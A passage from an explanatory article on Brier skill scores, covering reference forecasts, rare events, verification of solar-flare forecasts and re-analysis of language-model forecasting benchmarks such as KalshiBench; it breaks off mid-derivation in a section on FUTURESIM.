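Pooled references remain common. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, calculates the BSS with a single event rate for all locations, estimated from the evaluation data. If the event were being close to a cyclone, a forecast would gain skill over that reference by assigning low probabilities in regions that never have cyclones. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) likewise uses one event rate for each time period across prediction-market questions from nine domains. Some of the language models' lead over that rate may come from assigning low probabilities to types of question that usually resolve "no".

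### Questions with mixed event rates

Giving each group its own rate removes the false skill, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that an average Brier score over mixed questions mostly reflects skill on the near-even ones. Their example has 50 questions with an event rate of 50% and 50 with a rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly, which lowers the Brier score on those questions from 0.0475 to 0, but gives 50% for every question in the first group. The other gives 5% for every rare question and lowers the score on the first group from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster gets the better average, about 0.10 against 0.125.

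Whether a skill score changes this ranking depends on how the evaluator combines the two groups:

| Measure | Perfect on rare events | Better on even questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| BSS against the pooled rate of 27.5% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| BSS against each group's rate, errors pooled | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Average of the two groups' BSS | 0.50 | 0.20 |

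Only the last method puts the first forecaster ahead. The methods in the second and third rows keep the order of the Brier scores because each divides both forecasters' scores by the same number.

Paleka and colleagues go further and write that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to distinguish 40% chances from 60% chances. With equal numbers of questions, this is true only if the rare events have a rate below about 1%. Telling 40% chances from 60% chances lowers the Brier score by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24, whereas perfectly predicting events with a 5% rate lowers it by 0.0475. The second forecaster in their example lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.15, which takes much more skill, something like correctly separating 18% chances from 82% chances.

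It is also debatable whether giving more weight to questions with event rates near 50% is a fault. Always predicting 5% for the rare events already gives a small squared error, so even a perfect model could lower the Brier score only slightly. But if missing a rare event would do great harm, squared error is a poor measure of the forecasts' value.

### Pooling errors or averaging skill scores

Hamill and Juras offer both of the last two methods in the table as alternatives to the pooled rate. They are more closely related than they look. Pooling the errors with group references gives

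BSS = Σ w_g b_g(1 − b_g) BSS_g / Σ w_g b_g(1 − b_g)

where BSS_g is the skill score within group g. This is also an average of the groups' skill scores, but it gives more weight to groups with event rates near 50%. The hospital with a rate of 45% gets 84% of the weight, although it has only half the patients.

Hamill and Juras demonstrate the effect by changing the event on their islands to a temperature above 2. Forecasts for the first island are worthless, while those for the second have a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperature. As temperatures on the second island become more variable, its event rate rises from about 3% to 26%, and the combined score rises even though the correlation does not change. The second island's weight in the formula grows from a little over half to 89%, whereas a plain average of the two islands' scores would keep it at half.

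The drawback of the plain average is its sensitivity to rare events. Suppose a forecaster has a BSS of 0.40 on questions with a 50% event rate, but predicts 10% for an equal number of events with a rate of 1%. This error of 9 percentage points gives a BSS of −0.82 on the rare events, which brings the average down to −0.21. Pooling the errors, with each group's own event rate still as its reference, gives 0.35.

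A small group may have no skill score, because nobody or everybody in it has the event. The incentive to hedge is also strongest when there are few cases. The bias that Wheatcroft found in ratios of noisy scores is larger in small samples, and averaging over many groups doesn't remove it.

For a single summary figure, it is usually safer to pool the errors across groups, using a separate reference for each group. A plain average of the groups' skill scores makes sense if every group has plenty of events and a given proportional improvement is equally valuable in each. With enough data, the separate scores are more informative than either summary. Hamill and Juras also recommend scoring the reference forecasts themselves to confirm that the chosen method gives them no skill.

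### How finely to divide the cases

Smaller groups make the reference harder to beat, partly because each group's event rate is calculated from the same outcomes it is scored on. With five patients per group, the reference's Brier score is on average a fifth lower than the score from predicting the group's true rate. Someone who predicted the true rate in every group would therefore have a skill score of about −0.25 with the errors pooled. With one patient per group, the reference is the outcome itself, so no prediction can beat it.

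Hamill and Juras suggest estimating the rates from independent data or, failing that, by cross-validation, which keeps the cases being scored apart from those used to estimate the rate. With groups of five, each patient's reference would then be the rate among the other four. The comparison would then favor the model instead of the reference, because a rate estimated from four patients is so noisy that predicting the true rate gets a skill score of about 0.20. That score is fair if users would have only four earlier patients to go on, but not if they have years of records.

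A sensible rule is to divide cases only by features that users know in advance and for which they could easily look up an event rate, such as the hospital or the month.

Another solution is to redefine the event so that its rate is the same everywhere. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022) counts a location as above normal if its value falls in the upper third of those recorded there on the same date in 1981–2010. The reference probability is then one third for every place and date. Hamill and Juras recommend this approach but caution that it may no longer answer the original question. A farmer worried about frost needs to know whether the temperature will fall below freezing, however common that is at the location.

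### Persistence, existing models and market prices

An event rate is not always the best simple forecast. *Persistence* predicts that the latest outcome will repeat itself, so after a wet day it gives rain a 100% chance. If consecutive outcomes have a correlation of c, three simple forecasts have these Brier scores in the long run:

- event rate: b(1 − b)
- persistence: 2(1 − c) b(1 − b)
- b plus c times the last outcome's distance from b: (1 − c²) b(1 − b)

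Persistence beats the event rate when c is above one half, and the combination is at least as good as either. If it rains on 30% of days and c is 0.5, the combination predicts a 65% chance of rain after a wet day and 15% after a dry one. A model with a BSS of 0.20 against the event rate would have a BSS of −0.07 against the combination.

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, noted general agreement that the most accurate naive method should be the reference. He wrote that the advantage of combining climatology and persistence had been known for about 30 years but had hardly affected practice. He expected many weather forecasts to lose skill if evaluators adopted the combination as the reference.

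Persistence is also a strong baseline in health monitoring. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* compared simple rules for predicting people's next answers in seven mobile-health datasets. Repeating the person's last answer worked best in four datasets, and averaging the person's earlier answers worked best in the other three.

When a model is meant to replace another, the natural reference is the existing model. A new relapse model with a Brier score of 0.084 has a BSS of 0.07 against the event rate, but −0.05 against an existing calibrated model that scores 0.080. A hospital using the older model would lose accuracy by switching. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* warns of "weak comparator" bias, in which developers make a new algorithm look good by testing it against poor alternatives or none. It recommends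 comparisons with both uninformed guessing and the best current technology.

For questions traded on a prediction market, the price is already a probability. It is the fairer reference when the forecaster can see it, because copying it would otherwise count as skill. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a language-model forecasting system, cites an earlier benchmark in which the best overall language-model forecaster had market prices in its prompt. That forecaster had a Brier score of 0.109 on the market questions, while the prices alone scored 0.096. Its BSS is therefore about 0.56 against a constant 50%, but −0.14 against the prices. The report's own system also saw the prices and scored 0.075, a BSS of 0.22 against them.

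Paleka and colleagues recommend that ambitious benchmarks measure how much a model improves on the human crowd's forecasts, partly because those forecasts may reach the model through its training data or web searches anyway. Such a benchmark can give the model past market prices. The market price used for comparison has to date from the moment of the forecast, since a later one may reflect news that the forecaster could not have had.

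The market is such a strong reference that real differences from it are small and take many questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent whose Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the market's needs about 350 resolved predictions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A negative skill score against the market is also weaker evidence of ignorance than one against the event rate, because a forecaster can know a good deal and still know less than the traders.

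## What does the score show when the event is rare?

When an event is rare, a constant forecast of the event rate is hard to beat by a wide margin. Nearly all of that forecast's squared error comes from the few cases in which the event happens. A model can remove much of that error only by giving those cases high probabilities in advance, which nobody can do for most rare events. Good models of rare events therefore often have a BSS close to 0.

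### The ceiling for a calibrated model

A calibrated model has no calibration error, and the event frequency at each prediction equals the prediction itself. Its resolution is therefore the variance of its predictions, Var(p), which gives

BSS = Var(p) / [b(1 − b)]

Suppose that an event happens to 1% of people, and a model picks out 5% of the population who have a 10% risk. Half of all the events occur in this group. The other 95% of people have a risk of about 0.53%, which is 19 times lower. The variance is

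Var(p) = 0.05 × (0.10 − 0.01)² + 0.95 × (0.0053 − 0.01)² = 0.00043

Dividing by 0.0099 gives a BSS of only 0.04. The AUC is 0.73, about the same as for the earlier relapse model, which had a BSS of 0.11 at an event rate of 10%.

If every risk were ten times smaller, the high-risk group would still have 19 times the risk of the rest, and the AUC would still be 0.73. The BSS, however, would be 0.004, because dividing every risk by ten divides their variance by 100 but b(1 − b) by only about ten.

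The highest probability that the model ever gives also limits the score. Call it h. Since p² is never larger than hp, the average of p² is at most hb, and the variance is at most hb − b². For a calibrated model, then,

BSS ≤ (h − b)/(1 − b)

When the event rate b is small, the highest BSS a calibrated model can reach is roughly h, the highest risk it gives anyone. If the event rate is 1% and the model never gives anyone a risk above 10%, its BSS can't exceed about 0.09, however well it ranks people. To reach a BSS of 0.5, it would have to give some people a risk above 50%.

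A calibrated model's BSS is easier to understand as the average prediction for cases that had the event minus the average for cases that did not. Medical statisticians call this difference the discrimination slope. In a calibrated model, a share p of the cases with prediction p have the event. The average prediction is therefore (average of p²)/b for cases with the event and (b − average of p²)/(1 − b) for cases without it. Subtracting the second from the first gives Var(p)/[b(1 − b)] again. In the 1% example, the two averages are 5.3% and 1.0%.

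### Deaths from bleeding

A large medical study shows that good predictions can have a small score. *Validation of the BATT score for prehospital risk stratification* (Ageron, Coats and colleagues, 2021) tested a points system that predicts death from bleeding after an injury. Ambulance crews can add up the points at the scene from the patient's age, blood pressure, consciousness, breathing, pulse and type of injury. The system is meant for deciding who should get tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding.

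The test covered 104,862 patients in England and Wales, of whom 1,219, or 1.16%, died early with evidence of bleeding. The registry didn't record deaths from bleeding as such. The AUC was 0.90, and the average predicted risk was 1.15%, very close to the actual rate. The Brier score was 0.0107, compared with 0.0115 for the constant prediction, and the reported BSS was 6%. The average predicted risk was 6.5% for patients who had this outcome and 1.1% for the others, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. The BSS is close to this gap, as it should be for a well-calibrated model. It is slightly higher, probably because the predictions for higher-risk patients were a little too low.

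A scaled Brier score of 0% means no improvement on predicting 1.16% for everyone. Ageron and colleagues mistakenly write that it means perfect accuracy, and their abstract cites their score of 6% as evidence of good accuracy. Their predictions were good, but the evidence for this is the AUC and the calibration.

They recommend treating patients with two or more points. About 76% of the patients met this threshold, including about 99% of those who died from bleeding. The rule would spare the other 24% the drug. The risk of death from bleeding was more than 30 times as high above the threshold as below it. Yet if the only two predictions were the death rates in these two groups, the BSS would be about 0.003.

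### Understating a small risk

Squared error also penalizes understating a small risk only slightly. For an event with a 1% rate, predicting 0.1% for every case lowers the BSS by 0.008, and predicting 0 lowers it by only 0.01. An insurer that set premiums using the 0.1% prediction would collect about a tenth of the money it needed for claims.

The most common alternative is the logarithmic score. Its penalty for a prediction p is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, so it is also strictly proper. It can be turned into a skill score in the same way as the Brier score, by comparing the average penalty with that of always predicting b.

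| Prediction for an event with a 1% rate | BSS | Logarithmic skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.010 | minus infinity |
| 0.1% | −0.008 | −0.25 |
| 0.5% | −0.003 | −0.03 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | −0.010 | −0.06 |
| 10% | −0.82 | −1.27 |

Overstating the risk tenfold lowers the BSS 100 times as much as understating it tenfold. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for overstating is about five times as large. A forecast of "never" also gets the same BSS as a forecast of 2%.

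The logarithmic score has a higher ceiling for rare events too. The calibrated model that finds the 5% of people with a 10% risk has a logarithmic skill score of 0.15 and a BSS of 0.04. If every risk were a tenth as large, the logarithmic skill score would fall only to 0.11, while the BSS would fall to 0.004.

### Jewson's objection

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks this behaviour is bad enough to abandon the Brier score. If an event has a true probability of 10%, a constant forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.10, which is better than the 0.1125 for a constant forecast of 25%. Jewson calls the forecast of 0 a disaster because it rules out something that happens in one trial out of ten, whereas 25% is merely inexact. In his second example, the true probability is 1 in 1,000, and a forecast of 0 again scores better than a forecast of 1 in 400.

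Jewson thinks people compare small probabilities by their ratio rather than their difference. He would judge forecasts by their likelihood, the probability they gave to the full set of observed outcomes. (The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, averaged over the cases.) His argument concerns people who don't yet know what decisions they will base on the forecasts, since those who do know can compare forecasts by their consequences.

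Jewson adds that the Brier score "will over-encourage prediction of very small or zero probabilities". Taken literally, this is wrong, because under a strictly proper score a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% expects to score better by reporting 10% than by reporting 0. Both of Jewson's forecasts have a negative BSS, −0.11 and −0.25, so someone who knows the event rate should use neither. The dispute is about how to rank two wrong forecasts, and different strictly proper scores can give different rankings.

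Hoessly repeats the example and explains the ranking. An error of size e adds e² to the expected Brier score whatever the true risk is, so the forecast closer to the true risk in percentage points always has the lower (better) expected score. In this example, the errors are 10 and 15 percentage points. He accepts that people may also care about the direction of an error, especially when the true risk is near 0 or 1.

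A weaker version of Jewson's complaint is still valid. A forecaster who can't tell whether a risk is 0.1% or 1% would barely improve their Brier score by finding out, although the difference may matter a great deal to someone who insures against the event.

The logarithmic score is infinitely bad if the event happens even once after a forecast of 0, regardless of all the other forecasts. Zeros can easily arise from rounding, or from counting how many of a small number of model runs produce the event. An evaluator can replace zeros with a minimum probability, but the result can depend heavily on the minimum chosen.

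The likelihood favours Jewson's preferred forecast of 25% only if the event happens at least once, although he states that it does so in all samples. In ten trials with a probability of 10%, there is a 35% chance that the event never happens, and then the forecast of 0 has a perfect likelihood. For rare events it makes sense to report both the Brier score and the likelihood, but no score can make up for having too few events.

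### Why the number of events matters more than the number of cases

In the earlier example with a 1% event rate, the constant's squared error minus the model's is 0.17 for a high-risk person who has the event and between −0.01 and 0.01 for everyone else. High-risk people who have the event are one in 200 of the population, but they account for 97% of the variance in this difference.

A sample of 1,000 people contains about ten events, five of them in the high-risk group. The standard error of the BSS is then about 0.04, as large as the score. With 10,000 people and 100 events, the standard error falls to about 0.012. But if every risk were ten times smaller, a sample of 10,000 would also contain only about ten events, and the standard error would again be about as large as the score.

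*From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026), a paper on designing clinical validation studies, similarly concludes that the precision of estimated risk differences depends on the number of events and on how evenly the cases divide between the groups. Its formulas need at least 5 to 10 expected events per model parameter to work, but ten events would be far too few to establish the skill of the model above.

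Reviewers of medical models often apply a stricter limit. *Risk prediction models for cardiac rupture after acute myocardial infarction*, a systematic review, rated two of four external validation studies at high risk of bias because they had fewer than 100 events or fewer than 1,000 patients. With 100 events, the model above would normally score clearly above 0, but the 95% interval for its score would still run from about 0.02 to 0.07.

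With a few dozen events, even predictions that match the true probabilities can score worse than predicting the event rate for every case. This happened in 6% of samples in one of Hoessly's simulations, where each sample had about 30 events among 300 cases.

Sometimes an event is too rare for the forecasts to be assessed meaningfully. Murray, Bingham and colleagues (2017), in *Flare forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre*, checked British forecasts of solar flares, which are sudden bursts of radiation from the Sun. One archive held a year of forecasts, issued four times a day, but no flares of the strongest class, X, occurred in that year. Another held 31 months of forecasts, issued twice a day, and covered 18 X-class flares. Murray and colleagues judged that both archives had too few X-class flares for a meaningful analysis, so they reported results only for the next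 class down, M.

### Twenty-six years of solar-flare forecasts

Solar flares can disrupt radio and radar and endanger astronauts. The longest test of flare forecasts comes from the United States, where the government's Space Weather Prediction Center publishes daily forecasts for each of the next three days. They give the probability of at least one M-class flare and the probability of at least one X-class flare. An X-class flare is at least ten times as strong as the weakest M-class flare. The forecasters start from the past flare rates of similar sunspot groups and adjust them by judgement.

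Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, compared these probabilities with what happened on 9,828 days. M-class flares occurred on 2,021 days (20.6%) and X-class flares on 254 (2.6%). They also tested several methods that cost nothing to run:

- Persistence, as in the previous section, repeats the latest outcome.
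- "Climatology" is the past flare frequency on days with a similar sunspot number and a similar time since the last flare. It is not the constant event rate.
- Logistic regression and Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, use the same two inputs.
- The baseline average is the mean of the simple methods' probabilities.

The study reports Brier scores but no skill scores. Dividing by b(1 − b), which is 0.163 for M-class flares and 0.0252 for X-class flares, gives these results for the next day:

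| Forecast | BS, M-class | BSS, M-class | BS, X-class | BSS, X-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Baseline average | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.07 | −1.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.4 |
| "Climatology" | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.4 to 0 |
| Persistence | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.36 | −1.20 | 0.43 | −16 |

The ranges are wide because the study rounds Brier scores to two decimals. A reported score of 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, and for an event this rare, the BSS would be 0.4 at the low end and 0 at the high end. (The baseline average for X-class flares has a Brier score of 0.07 in one of the study's tables and 0.05 in another. The 0.05 would give a BSS of −1.0.) Camporeale and Berger have published their data and code, so anyone can calculate the exact scores.

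Other figures in the study narrow the range for persistence. By the previous section's formula, the BSS of persistence is 2c − 1, where c is the correlation between consecutive days. The study's tables imply that c is 0.46 for M-class flares and 0.19 for X-class flares. The resulting scores, −0.08 and −0.62, confirm the −0.1 and the −0.6.

### The case against the official forecast

The official forecast has the best or joint best Brier score, but Camporeale and Berger conclude that it does not outperform the simple methods. They give the score little weight because a forecast of "never" would score 0.026 for X-class flares, and a low score may reflect cautious probabilities instead of skill.

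That criticism is fair for the raw score but largely doesn't apply to the BSS. A constant forecast of "never" has a BSS of −0.26 for M-class flares and −0.03 for X-class flares. Caution alone can't raise the BSS above 0, so it can't explain the official forecast's 0.33. For X-class flares, rounding makes it impossible to tell from the BSS whether caution explains the official score, but the official forecast's AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.60 for persistence, shows that its probabilities were informative.

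Camporeale and Berger rely mainly on measures for yes/no forecasts, counting any probability of 50% or more as a "yes". By this rule, the official forecast correctly predicted 53% of the days with M-class flares, compared with 57% for persistence and 59% for the baseline average. All three had almost the same Heidke skill score, which measures how much yes/no forecasts improve on chance. For days with X-class flares, the official forecast correctly predicted only 8%, compared with 21% for persistence.

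X-class flares happen on 2.6% of days, so a calibrated forecaster would rarely have reason to give one a probability as high as 50%. The official forecasters did so on only about 50 of the 9,828 days. The low detection rate at that threshold reflects how hard the flares are to predict, as well as the quality of the forecasts.

Camporeale and Berger also looked for the threshold that maximizes the true skill statistic, which is the share of flare days with a "yes" forecast minus the share of quiet days with one. For the official next-day forecasts, the best threshold was 20% for M-class flares and 5% for X-class flares. They believe a well-calibrated forecast would have its best threshold near 50%, and they take the low values as a sign of serious calibration problems.

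This inference is mistaken. *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares* (Nishizuka, Kubo and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 proof by Kubo that the best threshold for a reliable forecast is the event rate, b. Suppose a group of days has flare frequency f, and we change their forecast from "no" to "yes". The share of flare days with a "yes" rises in proportion to f/b, and the share of quiet days with a "yes" rises in proportion to (1 − f)/(1 − b). The first increase is larger exactly when f is greater than b.

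The event rate was 20.6% for M-class flares and 2.6% for X-class flares. The official forecasters use a fixed list of probabilities, which for X-class flares begins with 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, so the first value above the event rate is 5%. The thresholds that Camporeale and Berger found are therefore what a calibrated forecast would produce. They don't prove that the forecasts were calibrated, since a miscalibrated forecast can have the same best threshold. The study's reliability diagrams are better evidence, and they show that next-day M-class forecasts were about right, while X-class probabilities above 20% were too high. Camporeale and Berger call the X-class forecasts overconfident in one place and, because of the low threshold, underconfident in another.

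### What remains of the criticism

The table overstates the official forecast's advantage over persistence, because persistence gives only yes/no answers. If persistence instead forecast the frequency of flares after flare days and after quiet days, its BSS would be c², which is 0.21 for M-class flares and 0.04 for X-class flares. The official forecast's 0.33 is still better, but by much less than in the table.

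The baseline average is harder to beat. The official forecast's BSS for next-day M-class flares is about 0.08 when the baseline average is the reference, and rounding means it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.16. The baseline average comes this close even though it includes Naive Bayes, whose own BSS is −1.20. A better-calibrated mixture of the same methods might well match the forecasters. For forecasts three days ahead, the official forecast and logistic regression both have a Brier score of 0.13.

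So there is good reason to doubt that the official forecast adds much to what can be predicted from two freely available numbers. According to the abstract, the forecast also fails to outperform the baselines on probabilistic measures, but in the study's tables it has the lowest or joint lowest Brier score, and the highest AUC, for both classes of flare at all three lead times.

The journal *Space Weather* published Camporeale and Berger's study in October 2025, and the forecasters do not seem to have published a reply. The same problem came up at a European meeting that autumn. *TDM02 Report ESWW2025*, a summary by the space-weather association E-SWAN, says that comparisons of flare forecasts need several measures because no universal one exists, and it stresses the value of human forecasters. *Validation of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's solar flare forecasting* (Crown, 2012)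 had already used the BSS to score the same agency's forecasts from 1996 to 2008, before converting them into yes/no answers.

### Other flare models

In other studies too, yes/no measures and the BSS can rate the same flare model very differently. Nishizuka and colleagues compared two versions of a neural network that predicts flares of class M or above from individual regions of the Sun, where the event rate was 3.2%. They trained the first version with flares weighted 50 times as heavily as other cases, which distorts probabilities much as rebalancing does. Its AUC was 0.96, but the curve on its reliability diagram lay in the region of negative skill. The second version, trained without the weights, had an AUC of 0.93 and a BSS of 0.30. The highest true skill statistic was nearly the same for both, at 0.80 for the first version and 0.77 for the second.

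A BSS of 0.30 is impressive for such a rare event. By the ceiling formula, a calibrated model could reach it only by giving some cases a probability above about 32%. However, there were far fewer independent events than positive cases. Every hour, the network made a forecast for the next 24 hours, so a single flare could count as the event in up to 24 forecasts.

A model with a low ceiling can easily score below zero if the event rate changes. Doubling every prediction in the 1% example would lower its BSS from 0.04 to −0.01. *Flare Forecasting Using the Evolution of McIntosh Sunspot Classifications* (McCloskey, Gallagher and Bloomfield, 2018) gives an example with two methods based on the past flare rates of different types of sunspot group. The rates came from 1988–1996, but the methods were tested on 1996–2008, when flares of class M or above were only about half as frequent. For these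 flares, the BSS was −0.36 for the method that used each group's current type and −0.15 for the one that also used its change over the past day. The resolution was only 0.003 and 0.009, so perfect recalibration would have raised the two scores to no more than about 0.08 and 0.24.

For flares of class C or above, which are more common, McCloskey and colleagues scaled down the old rates to fit the new period. This raised the BSS from −0.09 to 0.09 for the first method and from 0.09 to 0.20 for the second.

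The measures can also disagree when the event is common. *SHAPE* (2026) tested a newer flare model in a period when M-class flares were common and the constant forecast had a Brier score of 0.235. The model's Heidke skill score was 0.335, slightly below the 0.353 for persistence, and the report concludes that the model has not clearly beaten the simplest baseline. But the model's BSS was 0.163 (95% interval 0.136 to 0.188), while persistence would have a BSS of about −0.29 as issued and 0.12 after recalibration. The model probably does contain more information than persistence, though the advantage is modest.

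### Warnings for astronauts

Camporeale and Berger are most worried about X-class flares that come after a long quiet period, because astronauts may then be working outside a shelter. They selected days that followed more than 30 days without such a flare, and counted an official probability of 5% or more as a warning.

| | X-class flare | No X-class flare | Flare frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 56 | 1,257 | 4.3% |
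| No warning | 10 | 5,735 | 0.17% |

They stress that the forecast missed 10 of the 66 flares and that about 96% of the warnings were false. Both statements are correct, but a flare was about 25 times as likely after a warning as without one. The warnings, taken as yes/no forecasts, have an AUC of 0.83. If the forecast probabilities were just the two frequencies in the last column, the BSS would be about 0.03. This is close to the score of the hypothetical model at the start of the section, and for the same reason: a flare was unlikely even on the riskier days. With a threshold of 5%, a high share of false warnings is unavoidable, since a calibrated forecast of 5% is followed by no flare 95% of the time.

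Their other test concerns the three days after an X-class flare, when mission planners want to know whether it is safe to go out again. Another X-class flare occurred on 151 of the 765 days in this test, or about 20%, so a calibrated forecaster would have stayed above 5% on most of them. The official probability was below 5% on only 38 of the 614 days without another flare, which Camporeale and Berger see as a strong bias towards warning too often. But the 5% threshold is too low to show whether the forecasters recognized the quieter days, which would take a threshold nearer 20% or the probabilities themselves.

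Whether 56 correct warnings justify 1,257 false ones depends on how the burden of keeping astronauts inside compares with the harm from a missed flare. Measures such as net benefit take this into account, but the BSS and the share of false warnings do not.

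## What do negative scores of language-model forecasters mean?

Researchers now test how well language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, forecast real events, and several tests have produced negative Brier skill scores. Some of these scores compare a model with the event rate, and others compare it with giving no answer or with a prediction market. In the test that uses the event rate, an ambiguous instruction probably explains most of the bad scores.

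### Five models on 300 questions

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. Nel tested five leading models of the time on 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The event happened in 40% of the questions, so always predicting the event rate would have given a Brier score of 0.241.

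| Model | Correct yes/no answers | BS | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −0.407 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −0.437 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −0.446 |
| GPT-5.2 (extended reasoning) | 65.3% | 0.433 | −0.799 |

Nel concludes that four of the five models do worse than the base rate, and describes their probabilities as worse than uninformed guessing. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, citing GPT-5.2, which wrote by far the longest answers and had the worst score.

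The models' accuracy and skill scores are hard to reconcile. All five models were right more often than answering "no" every time, which would have been right about 60% of the time. Yet four of them have skill scores far below −0.04, the score for giving every question a 50% chance.

Nel sorted each model's probabilities into ten bins and published the results, so one can calculate the calibration error and the resolution. (The published table labels the frequencies in the bins "accuracy", but they are the shares of questions that resolved "yes". For GPT-5.2 they add up to 121 questions, the number of events, whereas the model gave 196 correct answers.)

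| Model | REL | RES |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.193 | 0.004 |

Claude's resolution is larger than its calibration error, so its score is slightly positive. GPT-5.2 has a very large calibration error and almost no resolution. Forecasts unrelated to the outcomes would have a resolution of 0.004 by chance with six occupied bins and 300 questions, according to the formula of Ferro and colleagues. GPT-5.2's average probability of "yes" was 80%, twice the event rate, and this overestimate accounts for about −0.65 of its score of −0.80.

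### One number with two meanings

Nel told each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer is "yes". Nel then explained calibration in the prompt by saying that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time. That explanation fits the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave, rather than its confidence in "yes".

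GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, so at least 230 of its "no" answers came with a probability of 50% or more. These numbers are much more plausibly the model's confidence in its own answer than its probability of "yes". If so, an answer of "no" with 90% meant a 10% chance of the event, but the scoring counted it as 90%.

Judging by their totals, the other models seem to have the same problem to different degrees. The last column shows each model's estimated score if every number had been treated as confidence in the answer given.

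| Model | "No" answers | Probabilities of "yes" below 50% | Published BSS | Estimated BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | −0.41 | 0.08 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | −0.45 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

Claude mostly followed the instruction as Nel intended. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to have switched between the two meanings from one question to the next. (The bins leave out one forecast from DeepSeek and three from Qwen, probably because they were exactly 0%, but this makes little difference.)

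All this is an inference from published totals, not from the individual answers, but two other figures support it. First, the event happened in only 34% of the 104 questions on which GPT-5.2 gave a number above about 90%. Yet another of Nel's tables shows that the model's answers at this level of confidence were wrong only 28% of the time. Both can be true only if roughly 40 or more of the answers were a correct "no".

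The second is the information in the answers themselves. When GPT-5.2 answered "yes", the event happened 62% of the time, compared with 34% when it answered "no". Predicting 62% for every "yes" and 34% for every "no" would give a BSS of 0.06, slightly above Claude's published score. If the numbers had been probabilities of "yes", they should have contained at least as much information as the yes-or-no answers, but their resolution is no better than chance.

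The estimates in the last column come from a short calculation. Let c be the model's confidence in its answer, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is then the average of (c − z)², which equals

average of c² − 2 × average of cz + average of z

The bins give the first term, and the third is the share of correct answers. The middle term can be calculated from each model's average confidence and its average confidence when wrong, both of which Nel reports. For GPT-5.2 these are 80.1% and 76.9%, and the Brier score comes to about 0.246 instead of 0.433.

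### What is left of the conclusion

If this reading is right, three of the five models, rather than one, score above zero. With 300 questions, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06 or 0.07, which is too large to show that any of the five models is better or worse than the event rate. Claude's published score of 0.057 is also within one standard error of zero. It would fall to about −0.01 if each question were judged against the event rate of its own subject category, although some of the 13 categories contain so few questions that their rates are unfairly hard to beat.

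The published scores are still correct for anyone who used the numbers as the prompt defined them. A trading program that treated GPT-5.2's output as the probability of "yes" would have bet heavily on events that the model had forecast as unlikely. But a clearer prompt could fix this miscommunication without making the model any better at forecasting.

Nel's finding of overconfidence still holds, but in a milder form. On the new reading, GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time. This gap of 15 percentage points is similar to Qwen's 16 and Kimi's 12, and larger than DeepSeek's 9 and Claude's 5. The three models that Nel lists as having extended or enhanced reasoning have the three largest gaps. This partly supports the claim that reasoning harms calibration, but five models from five companies differ in too many other ways to test it.

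Nel does not seem to have published a correction or a rerun. A rerun would be cheap, since the questions and code are public and the original run cost about $44 for all five models. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, avoided the ambiguity by asking only for the probability that each market would resolve "yes", and found small calibration errors for many models. But their models also received news reports and current market prices, so the difference in results can't all be due to the wording.

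### When zero means giving no answer

*FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) reports negative skill scores that don't involve an event rate. The study tested AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps, on 330 questions about events from January to March 2026. The agents moved through the period one simulated day at a time, searched the news published up to that day, and revised their forecasts. The questions had no list of possible answers, so an agent had to come up with up to five itself and give each a probability.

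The score for a question is

BSS = 1 − Σ (p − y)²

where the sum covers the agent's answers and the correct one, and y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. An agent that gives no answer has assigned the correct one a probability of 0. The sum is then 1 and the score is 0.

Suppose an agent names one answer with probability p, and answers of this kind are right with probability q. It scores 1 − (1 − p)² if it is right and −p² if it is wrong, so its expected score is

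2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

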